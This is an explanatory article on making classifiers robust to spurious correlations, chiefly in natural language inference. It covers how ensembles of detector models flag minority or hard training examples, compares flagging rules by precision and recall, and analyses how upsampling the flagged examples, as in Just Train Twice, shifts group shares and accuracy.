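# Using ensembles of models to find hard or minority training examples, and upsampling those examples for robustness

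## What are minority and hard examples, and why do models fail on them?

A classifier learns from labelled training examples to assign each input one label from a fixed set. Those examples often contain a *spurious pattern*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the correct answer. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) give the example of cows and camels in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. If nearly all the camels in the training photographs stand in a desert, a classifier can do well by recognising sand, but it will then tend to fail on a camel that stands on grass. One family of remedies trains several models, finds the training examples that some of them get wrong or that they disagree about, and gives those examples more weight in a further round of training. How well this works depends on which examples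 the models get wrong and why.

### Two shortcuts in natural language inference

Much of the evidence on text comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. Contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral covers everything else. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked for one hypothesis per label. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and these samples:

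- entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

About 2,500 workers wrote some 570,000 hypotheses, well over two hundred each on average, and people who write that many sentences fall into habits.

A quick way to write a false caption is to negate the true one. Given "A boy in a large pool", a worker writes "Nobody is in a pool", and negation becomes a sign of contradiction. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found that *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* are strong signs of contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), the source of the pool example, reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" in its data was labeled contradiction.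 But if the premise is "A deserted swimming pool at night", the correct label for the same hypothesis is entailment. A classifier that relies on the word "nobody" will get this pair wrong, and if "nobody is" always appears with the contradiction label in the training data, no example there will correct the error.

Workers also made many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise in 8.8 percent of SNLI's entailment examples, but in only 0.2 percent of its neutral and contradiction examples. High word overlap therefore predicts entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) illustrate this shortcut with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The shortcut gives the right label when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis.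 It gives the wrong label when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same word overlap but does not entail the hypothesis.

Together, such habits make many labels predictable from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It never saw a premise, so it could not do the actual task, but it still labeled 67 percent of SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34 percent for always guessing the most common label.

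### Minority examples and hard examples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *minority examples* for examples that counter a spurious pattern. The deserted pool and the judge who pays the actor are both minority examples. Majority examples fit the pattern. Papers on images tend to call minority examples bias-conflicting and majority examples bias-aligned.

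An example is in the minority only relative to some pattern. McCoy and colleagues searched the training set of MNLI, a successor to SNLI that covers more kinds of text, and found 2,158 cases that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. But 133 of those 261 look like "I don't care" followed by "I care", with a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model can get these right by adding a second shortcut (negation in the premise alone means contradiction) while keeping the first. The 261 counterexamples may therefore weaken the overlap shortcut less than their number suggests.

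A *hard example* is one that models tend to get wrong or are unsure of, for whatever reason. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) measures hardness by the average probability that a model gives to the recorded label during training. It uses a separate test for minority examples, because the two can select different examples.

A mislabeled example can be hard without being a minority example. Suppose a worker had typed "The pets are sitting on a couch" into the entailment field by mistake. A model that understands the sentences will answer "contradiction" and be marked wrong, so the example is hard. Yet it contains no negation and shares hardly any words with its premise, so it runs against neither shortcut. Such examples are not rare. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of SNLI, the consensus differed from the writer's own label for 6.8 percent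 of those pairs, and nobody rechecked most of the training set. Some errors are worse because they look just like minority examples but teach the model something false, as would happen if "Nobody is in a pool" were mistakenly labeled an entailment of the premise about the boy in the pool.

Minority examples can also be easy. A strong model may handle the deserted pool easily, for example.

### Why training favours the pattern

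The scale of the imbalance is easiest to see where researchers have counted it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pooled and reshuffled the public MNLI data, put half into a new training set, and divided it into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. LaBonte and colleagues list the sizes:

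| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

The three labels are equally common overall, but among hypotheses with a negation word 76 percent are contradictions. (The word *not* is missing from the list, so plenty of negated sentences sit in the left-hand column.)

Standard training minimises the average loss, where the loss on one example measures how far the model's prediction lies from the label. With *N* examples in all and *n<sub>g</sub>* in group *g*, the average over examples is also a weighted sum of the average losses *L<sub>g</sub>* of the groups:

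$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i = \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{N}\,L_g$$

Entailments without a negation word have a weight of 33 percent in this sum, and entailments with one have 0.7 percent. A model that mislabelled all 3,513 negated entailments and negated neutral pairs would lose only 1.7 points of accuracy on the whole training set. McCoy and colleagues write that a loss of this kind offers "little incentive" to learn anything beyond a shortcut that usually works.

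For this reason, researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over the groups. The worst group isn't always the smallest. On MultiNLI, it tends to be the neutral pairs with a negation word, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), although fewer entailment pairs contain one.

Low weight cannot fully explain these failures, because a large network trained for long enough fits the minority examples too. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, until it correctly classified at least 99.9 percent of every training group. On new data, its accuracy was 82.5 percent on average but only 65.7 percent on the worst group. The network had probably memorized the minority examples one by one instead of learning a rule that applies to new ones.

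Tu and colleagues looked at when models do extract it. They sorted the contradicting and neutral pairs in MNLI by word overlap and removed them from the training set, highest overlap first. Then they tested the trained models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues had built to break the overlap shortcut. When the removed pairs amounted to 6.4 percent of the data, most of the pre-trained models did about as well as chance, while removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm. What robustness the models had must therefore have come largely from a few counterexamples. Only 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise, which is under 0.2 percent of the training set. (McCoy and colleagues' count of 261 is lower still.)

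The same experiments showed that BERT learns minority examples late. Average accuracy on held-out data stopped rising around the fifth pass through the training set, but accuracy on non-entailment pairs with high overlap kept rising until around the tenth. The training loss on such pairs took more than fifteen passes to come near zero. Stopping training when average accuracy levels off is therefore too early for the minority examples. Some minority patterns are also harder to learn than others. When trained directly on pairs like those in HANS, every model soon reached 100 percent accuracy. On pairs of questions with the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", the models had difficulty reaching 90 percent with nearly 12,000 training examples.

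### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. The models may differ in design, or only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of their data. People usually use ensembles to improve accuracy. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes averaging the predictions of many models as a very simple way to improve almost any learning algorithm, though it takes a lot of computation because every model has to run on every input. Ensembles can also be used without averaging, to flag training examples based on the different mistakes their members make.

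Knowledge distillation can avoid the computation needed to run a whole ensemble. A *student* model, often a small one, learns to match the predictions of a *teacher*, often a large one. The teacher supplies *soft predictions*, a probability for each label instead of a single answer. For the puppies and the stick, a teacher might give 0.80 to neutral, 0.15 to entailment and 0.05 to contradiction, so the student learns that the pair is closer to an entailment than to a contradiction. Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, trained the student to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the teacher's, summed over labels and examples. With several teachers, the student's target is the average of their probabilities. Distillation alone does not remove a shortcut, because a student that matches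 the probabilities of a teacher relying on one will learn it too.

### The test sets

SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 test pairs, all built on captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which takes its premises from ten genres of American English. Its 392,702 training pairs come from five of those genres, including fiction, telephone calls and travel guides. The *matched* test set uses the same five genres, while the *mismatched* test set uses the other five, which include fundraising letters, face-to-face conversation and the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

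SNLI-hard consists of the SNLI test items that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so clues in the hypothesis alone are of little use on it. That classifier had no access to the premise, so it could not use word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. SNLI-hard may therefore still contain items that the overlap shortcut solves.

HANS tests whether models rely on word overlap to predict entailment. McCoy and colleagues wrote templates for three versions of this shortcut: the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order, copies an unbroken stretch of it, or copies a complete clause. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not entail it. Each version has five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it fails. Each template generates 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. HANS has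 only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50 percent. A score near 50 can therefore mean that the model relies completely on the shortcut.

In *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected examples that were hard for particular models, without targeting a particular shortcut. They gave people a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a trained model would misclassify. Other people then checked the label. The team ran three rounds, training a stronger model for each new round. Only verified model errors went into the development and test sets, so the model that people attacked in the first round scores zero on that round's test set.

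Four further benchmarks come with known groups, so that researchers can compute worst-group accuracy:

| Benchmark | Task | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of an identity, such as a religion | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no such mention |
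| MultiNLI | NLI | negation word in the hypothesis | 206,175 | 1,521 negated entailments |

Papers that report worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI (MNLI) generally use the reshuffled version with six groups. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, while in the test set each kind appears equally often on land and on water. CivilComments has two versions, one with the four groups counted in the table and one that keeps the identities separate, and LaBonte and colleagues decline to compare accuracies across the two.

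### Adversarial and out-of-domain tests

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another because the tests change different things. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, distinguishes two cases. In the first, the test data come from domains absent from the training data, such as a new hospital, and the usual aim is low average error. In the second, every kind of example in the test data also appears in the training data, but in different proportions, and the aim is to do well on the kind where the model performs worst.

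MNLI-mismatched belongs to the first case. Its genres are new, but workers wrote its hypotheses under the same instructions and with the same habits, so the shortcuts still work. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier scored 53.9 percent on the matched set and 52.3 percent on the mismatched one. SNLI-hard is close to the second case. It has the same kind of captions and the same crowd of writers, but shortcuts fail on a much larger share of its examples. HANS mixes the two, since its templated sentences about judges and actors are also unlike almost anything in MNLI.

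So a gain on one kind of test doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. Koh and colleagues cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images. Stacey and Rei found that generating extra training text for new genres helped in those genres but did little for minority examples, and they designed a separate method for those examples.

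## How do the errors of several models flag a minority example?

A model that relies on a spurious pattern makes a mistake when the pattern points to the wrong label, as "nobody" does for the deserted pool. Anyone who has the labels can spot the mistake without knowing which pattern caused it. To find minority examples, researchers therefore train a *detector*, a model used only to pick out training examples for extra weight. They run it on the training data and put the examples it misclassifies in a *flagged set*.

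Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, did this with a single detector $\hat f$, which they trained in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps. Their flagged set is

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its recorded label. Nobody has to say in advance what the spurious pattern is. But the reasoning runs from effect to cause. A minority example tends to produce an error, yet errors have other causes too, and some minority examples produce none.

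### When an error points to a minority example

The detector has to pick up the spurious pattern before it learns the actual task. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for this in a setting with two labels, where each example has a core feature (the bird) and a spurious one (the background). Write $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ for the strengths of the two features, and $\alpha$ for the share of examples in which the spurious feature fits the label. If

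$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

then training begins with a period in which the expected loss is below log 2 on majority examples and above log 2 on minority examples. A coin toss between two labels has a loss of exactly log 2, so in this period the model leans towards the wrong answer on minority examples. When the pattern holds for 95 percent of the data, the factor $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.9, and the background need only be slightly stronger than the bird. At 60 percent the factor is 0.2, and the background must be more than five times as strong. The proof covers an idealised network. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a standard image classifier on Waterbirds, however, and its response to the background alone settled much faster than its response to the bird alone.

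The same procedure does harm if the core feature is the easier one. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, using two sets of coloured digits. In both, the digit's shape matches the label in 75 percent of the training images and its colour in 85 percent. They flagged examples with a pair of detectors and trained a final model to do well on both flagged and unflagged examples. This raised test accuracy from 37 to 71 percent when shape was the true task, but lowered it from 85 to 57 percent when colour was. The pooled training data look the same in both cases, so no detector could have told them apart, and a person has to decide whether the easy feature is the spurious one.

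LaBonte and colleagues found a less artificial exception on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls as training goes on. A detector stopped early therefore relies less on the pattern than one trained for longer.

The detector must also not have memorised the data. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trained a classifier on artificial inputs with a core feature and an easier-to-learn spurious feature that fit 90 percent of the labels. The classifier learned the spurious feature first, then shifted to the core feature to fit the remaining 10 percent. When they added random noise unique to each example, the classifier used the noise to memorise that 10 percent instead. It reached zero training loss but still relied on the spurious feature for new inputs. A detector that has memorised the data in this way makes no training errors, so it flags no examples.

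The usual precaution is to stop training early, but the right stopping point is hard to find. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results when they trained the detector for 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and worse results when they trained it for much less or much more time. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found that the share of minority examples a detector catches drops quickly as training continues, and at different speeds on Waterbirds and CelebA. Researchers therefore tend to choose the stopping point using validation examples with group labels, although these methods are meant for cases without such labels.

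Judging each example with a model that did not train on it also avoids memorisation. Pezeshki and colleagues split the training data at random between two models and flag an example if either model gets it wrong. Splitting alone was not enough, because an ordinary model would still get roughly half of the minority examples right. During training, they also replace some labels with the other model's confident but wrong predictions, which pushes both models further towards the pattern that most examples follow.

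Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead reasons that memorised answers are fragile, and so blurs each training image and flags it if a fully trained model changes its answer. On Waterbirds, this flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 minority images. The test covered one dataset and one training run.

Finally, the recorded label has to be right. On a mislabelled example, adding more good models only adds more apparent errors.

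### Why one detector is unreliable

Even when all these conditions hold, two detectors trained in the same way can flag different examples. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, measured the share of minority examples among the CelebA images that a single detector got wrong. That share varied widely with the learning rate and, at a fixed learning rate, by up to 4 percentage points with the random starting weights.

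The clearest evidence on text comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run began from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classification layer on top. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI's development set.

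They then tested the runs on HANS, the templated sentences that break the word-overlap shortcut. On non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent. This category has five kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | Example of a premise and a hypothesis it does not entail | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
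| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

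Low accuracy on such pairs is useful in a detector. The run that scored 0 percent on swapped subjects and objects would flag every such pair, while the run that scored 66 percent would miss two thirds of them. Their MNLI scores are nearly identical, so those scores can't be used to tell which run is the better detector. McCoy and colleagues tested on new sentences, but a detector usually has to make its errors on data it was trained on. Their figures therefore show how much runs can differ, but not how many minority examples a detector would catch in practice.

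MNLI is also a large dataset on which ordinary accuracy is stable across random seeds. But *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks and found that the seed noticeably changed average accuracy on many of the tasks.

### Rules for combining several detectors

With several detectors, there are different ways to decide which examples to flag. Let $M$ models each give a probability $p_m(c \mid x)$ to every label $c$, and let $\hat y_m(x)$ be the label to which model $m$ gives the highest probability. The *error count* is the share of models whose answer differs from the recorded label $y$:

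$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_m(x) \neq y\right]$$

Let $e$ be the fraction of models that get an example wrong. The *any-error rule* flags the example if $e > 0$, meaning at least one model gets it wrong. Stacey and Rei use this rule with eight models of the same architecture, and Pezeshki and colleagues use it with a pair of detectors. A majority rule flags an example if $e > 1/2$. Kim and colleagues use no cut-off and instead increase an example's weight with the number of models that get it wrong.

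Two other measures ignore the label. One is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the models, taken together, spread their probability over several labels:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c}\bar p(c \mid x)\log \bar p(c \mid x), \qquad \bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(c \mid x)$$

The other is *label-free disagreement*, the distance between the predictions of two models. LaBonte and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical:

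$$D(x) = \sum_{c}p_1(c \mid x)\log\frac{p_1(c \mid x)}{p_2(c \mid x)}$$

They compare a fully trained model with one stopped early and select the examples with the largest divergence.

The pair about the deserted pool, an entailment, shows how the measures differ. Suppose that two models see it, and that any probability not mentioned is split evenly between the other labels:

| Predictions of the two models | Error count | Entropy | Divergence |
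|---|---|---|---|
| Both give 0.90 to contradiction | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| One gives 0.90 to contradiction, the other 0.90 to entailment | 0.5 | 0.86 | 2.46 |
| Both give 0.40 to entailment | 0 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Both give 0.90 to entailment | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same entropy and divergence, although both models are wrong in one and right in the other. Without the label, a confident mistake that all the models share looks like a confident correct answer.

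The any-error rule flags an example if any model's prediction differs from the label, although people often describe it as flagging examples on which the models disagree. It does flag all of those, because when two models give different answers, at least one must be wrong. It also flags examples that all the models get wrong in the same way, which a check for disagreement would miss. When a spurious pattern is strong, these may be the most important examples.

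Label-free disagreement works on unlabelled data, so people need to label only the examples it selects. This is the idea behind query by committee, an older method that selects the next examples to label by where several models disagree. The error-based rules are closer to boosting, which trains models one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong.

### Precision and recall

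The *recall* of a flagged set is the share of all minority examples that it contains, and its *precision* is the share of the set that is minority examples. An artificial case shows how changing the flagging rule can raise one and lower the other.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, 500 of them in the minority group. Each model gets 60 percent of the minority examples and 5 percent of the majority examples wrong, and the models err independently within each group. One model then flags 300 minority and 475 majority examples. Most of the flagged examples are from the majority group because it is 19 times as large.

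With eight models, the chance that at least $k$ of them get an example wrong is

$$P(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{8}\binom{8}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{8-j}$$

where $q$ is 0.6 for a minority example and 0.05 for a majority example. This gives the following expected numbers:

| Flag an example if | Minority flagged (of 500) | Majority flagged (of 9,500) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the single model errs | 300 | 475 | 39% | 60% |
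| at least 1 of 8 errs (any-error rule) | 500 | 3,198 | 14% | over 99% |
| at least 2 of 8 err | 496 | 544 | 48% | 99% |
| at least 3 of 8 err | 475 | 55 | 90% | 95% |
| at least 4 of 8 err | 413 | 4 | 99% | 83% |
| at least 5 of 8 err (majority rule) | 297 | 0 | over 99% | 59% |

The any-error rule flags nearly every minority example, but also a third of the majority. The majority rule flags almost no majority examples, but no more of the minority than a single model. A cut-off of three does well on both counts. In practice nobody knows the two error rates, so it is hard to choose the best cut-off without some examples whose groups are known.

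Flagged sets from real detectors tend to have high recall and low precision. Liu and colleagues measured both for their single detector, counting only examples from the worst group:

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |

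These precision figures somewhat understate how well the flags find minority examples, because a flagged example from another minority group counts as a false alarm. The figures for Kumar's blurring test on Waterbirds, 36.6 percent precision and 70.4 percent recall, count both minority groups as targets.

The result on MultiNLI is still weak. The worst group is the 1,992 neutral pairs with a negation word. The detector's recall of 67.1 percent and precision of 2.2 percent for this group imply that it flagged about 60,000 examples, close to 30 percent of the training data. Negated neutral pairs were 2.2 times as common in the flagged set as in the training data, but negated entailments, the other minority group, were only 1.14 times as common. Contradictions without a negation word fell in between, at 1.35 times. Most of the detector's errors therefore had little to do with negation. Some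 may reflect other shortcuts, such as word overlap, and others may come from sentences that are simply difficult.

### When the models share their errors

The calculation assumed that the models err independently within each group. If all eight models make exactly the same errors, every rule flags the same 300 minority and 475 majority examples as a single model, and seven of the models are wasted. The models might also share their errors in only one of the two groups:

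| Where the eight models share their errors | Any-error rule: minority / majority flagged | Majority rule: minority / majority flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 500 / 3,198 | 297 / 0 |
| Everywhere | 300 / 475 | 300 / 475 |
| Only on minority examples | 300 / 3,198 | 300 / 0 |
| Only on majority examples | 500 / 475 | 297 / 475 |

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that an ensemble predicts better when its models' errors are more independent. Whether independent errors also help with flagging depends on the rule. The any-error rule, which flags an example if any model misclassifies it, works better when models misclassify different minority examples, because each new model catches some that the others missed. It works worse when they misclassify different majority examples, because each new model adds false alarms. The majority rule needs models to misclassify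 different majority examples, so that five of them rarely flag the same one.

A formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of extra models. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives the variance of the number of correct answers when every pair of models has the same correlation $\rho$. The same algebra gives the variance of the error count for examples on which each model errs with probability $q$:

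$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = \frac{q(1-q)}{M}\bigl(1 + (M-1)\rho\bigr)$$

If the models' errors are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), averaging $M$ models divides the variance by $M$. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging $M$ models reduces the variance only as much as averaging $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, eight models are equivalent to fewer than two independent models.

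McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs allow a rough check on real models. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the MNLI development set. If runs with an accuracy of 84 percent erred independently, they would agree on at most 73 percent. The higher agreement implies a correlation of at least about 0.74 between the errors of two runs. Some of this correlation is useful, because minority examples are harder for every model. But 0.74 is far higher than the correlation of 0.2 in the artificial case, where errors are independent within each group.

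In the same data, all 100 runs were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 development examples and wrong on the same 526. The any-error rule would flag the 3,289 examples that at least one run got wrong, about a third of the set, while a single run gets about 1,600 wrong. If the runs' errors were independent, the rule would have flagged almost every example. Some of the 526 examples that every run got wrong have high word overlap without being entailments, as one would expect of minority examples. Others require counting or knowledge of the world, and a few arguably have the wrong label.

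Using models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Measuring disagreement without labels would miss many of these errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that a failure goes unnoticed when every member of an ensemble gives the same wrong answer. On training data, comparing that answer with the recorded label can still reveal the error.

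### Where different errors come from

Changing the random seed is the simplest way to get different errors, but its effect depends on the type of example. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, it made a large difference on swapped subjects and objects and almost none on passives, where every run failed. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found two clusters among the same 100 runs. Runs that do well on examples with high word overlap lie in one basin, a region of low loss, and runs that do poorly lie in another, with a barrier between the two. The members of a small ensemble could all come from one basin by chance.

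McCoy and colleagues guessed that the runs would differ even more if each had its own pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Across 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, training went much the same way in all but a few outliers. This does not settle the question, because McCoy and colleagues' runs also looked alike until they were tested on HANS.

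Training each model on a different part of the data is more direct. Kim and colleagues train each committee member on its own random subset. Minority examples are rare, so most subsets contain few of them, and most members still learn the spurious pattern while differing in their other errors. This suits a rule based on the error count, which works when the models share errors on minority examples and make different errors elsewhere. Pezeshki and colleagues also train two models on different data, but then use each model's mistakes to make the other more like it. This keeps false alarms down under the any-error rule, provided both models have learned the spurious pattern well enough to fail on nearly all the minority examples.

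## What does upsampling the flagged examples do to training?

Once a detector has flagged its examples, the simplest next step is to train again and show those examples more often. Liu and colleagues call their version of this Just Train Twice (JTT). They take the flagged set $E$ from their briefly trained detector and build a new training set with $k$ copies of each flagged example and one copy of every other example. Then they train a second model on the new set. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, the second model minimises

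$$k\sum_{i \in E}\ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E}\ell_i$$

At $k = 1$ this is ordinary training. The number of epochs $T$ used to train the detector determines which examples are flagged, and $k$ determines how much they count. Liu and colleagues tried a few values of each and kept the pair with the best worst-group accuracy on validation examples with known groups. The table shows their choices and the resulting test accuracies in percent. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a rough ceiling, because it uses group labels during training and repeatedly shifts weight to the group with the highest loss.

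| Benchmark | $T$ | $k$ | Ordinary training: average / worst group | JTT: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 97.3 / 72.6 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 82.4 / 67.9 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 92.6 / 57.4 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

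Across the benchmarks, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by a mean of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by a mean of 4.2 points. Both changes were largest on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the only NLI benchmark, worst-group accuracy rose by 4.7 points and average accuracy fell by 3.8.

Upsampling the flagged examples is likely to lower accuracy somewhat when the test data resemble the training data. The spurious pattern gives the right answer for most of those test examples, so a model that stops using it will get some of them wrong. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression models, where some reliance on the spurious feature can lower the test loss.

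### How large the minority becomes

A flagged set contains both minority and majority examples, and upsampling copies them all. Let $s$ be the minority's share of the training set, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its false-flag rate (the share of majority examples that it flags). A minority example then appears $1 + (k-1)r$ times on average, and a majority example $1 + (k-1)f$ times. The minority's new share is therefore

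$$s_k = \frac{s\,[1+(k-1)r]}{s\,[1+(k-1)r] + (1-s)\,[1+(k-1)f]}$$

The share rises only if $r$ is larger than $f$. With $k = 6$, the artificial case of 500 minority and 9,500 majority examples gives these results:

| Flag an example if | Recall | False-flag rate | Minority copies / all copies | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no flagging | – | – | 500 / 10,000 | 5% |
| the single model errs | 60% | 5% | 2,000 / 13,875 | 14.4% |
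| at least 1 of 8 errs (any-error rule) | over 99% | 34% | 3,000 / 28,490 | 10.5% |
| at least 3 of 8 err | 95% | 0.6% | 2,875 / 12,650 | 22.7% |
| at least 5 of 8 err (majority rule) | 59% | 0% | 1,985 / 11,485 | 17.3% |

With eight models, the any-error rule finds nearly every minority example, but it also flags so many majority examples that the minority makes up a smaller share of the upsampled data than it does with one model. Going from one model to eight raises the average number of copies of a minority example from 4 to 6, a factor of 1.5, while the average for a majority example rises from 1.25 to 2.7, a factor of more than 2. The extra copies also make each pass through the data nearly three times as long as it would be without upsampling.

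More copies cannot fix this, because as $k$ grows, the single copies of unflagged examples make up less of the training data and the minority's share approaches the precision of the flagged set. For the any-error rule, that limit is 13.5 percent, which is lower than the minority's share with the single detector and six copies.

But a higher share isn't always better. The majority rule gives no extra weight to 203 of the 500 minority examples. That does little harm if minority examples are interchangeable, as they nearly are on Waterbirds. When Liu and colleagues swapped each flagged image there for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. But in NLI, a model that has learned to handle swapped subjects and objects may still fail on passives. If the detectors miss a whole kind of sentence, extra copies of the other kinds may not help.

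The same formula suggests why JTT gained so little on MultiNLI. The detector flagged close to 30 percent of the training set, so training on six copies of each flagged example raises the share of the worst group, neutral pairs with negation, from about 1.0 percent to only about 1.7 percent.

On Waterbirds the shift is much larger, and not all of it goes to the minority. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group is in the flagged set, from which one can work out roughly what 100 copies do:

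| Group | Images | Flagged | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 70 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 139 | 22% | 48% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |

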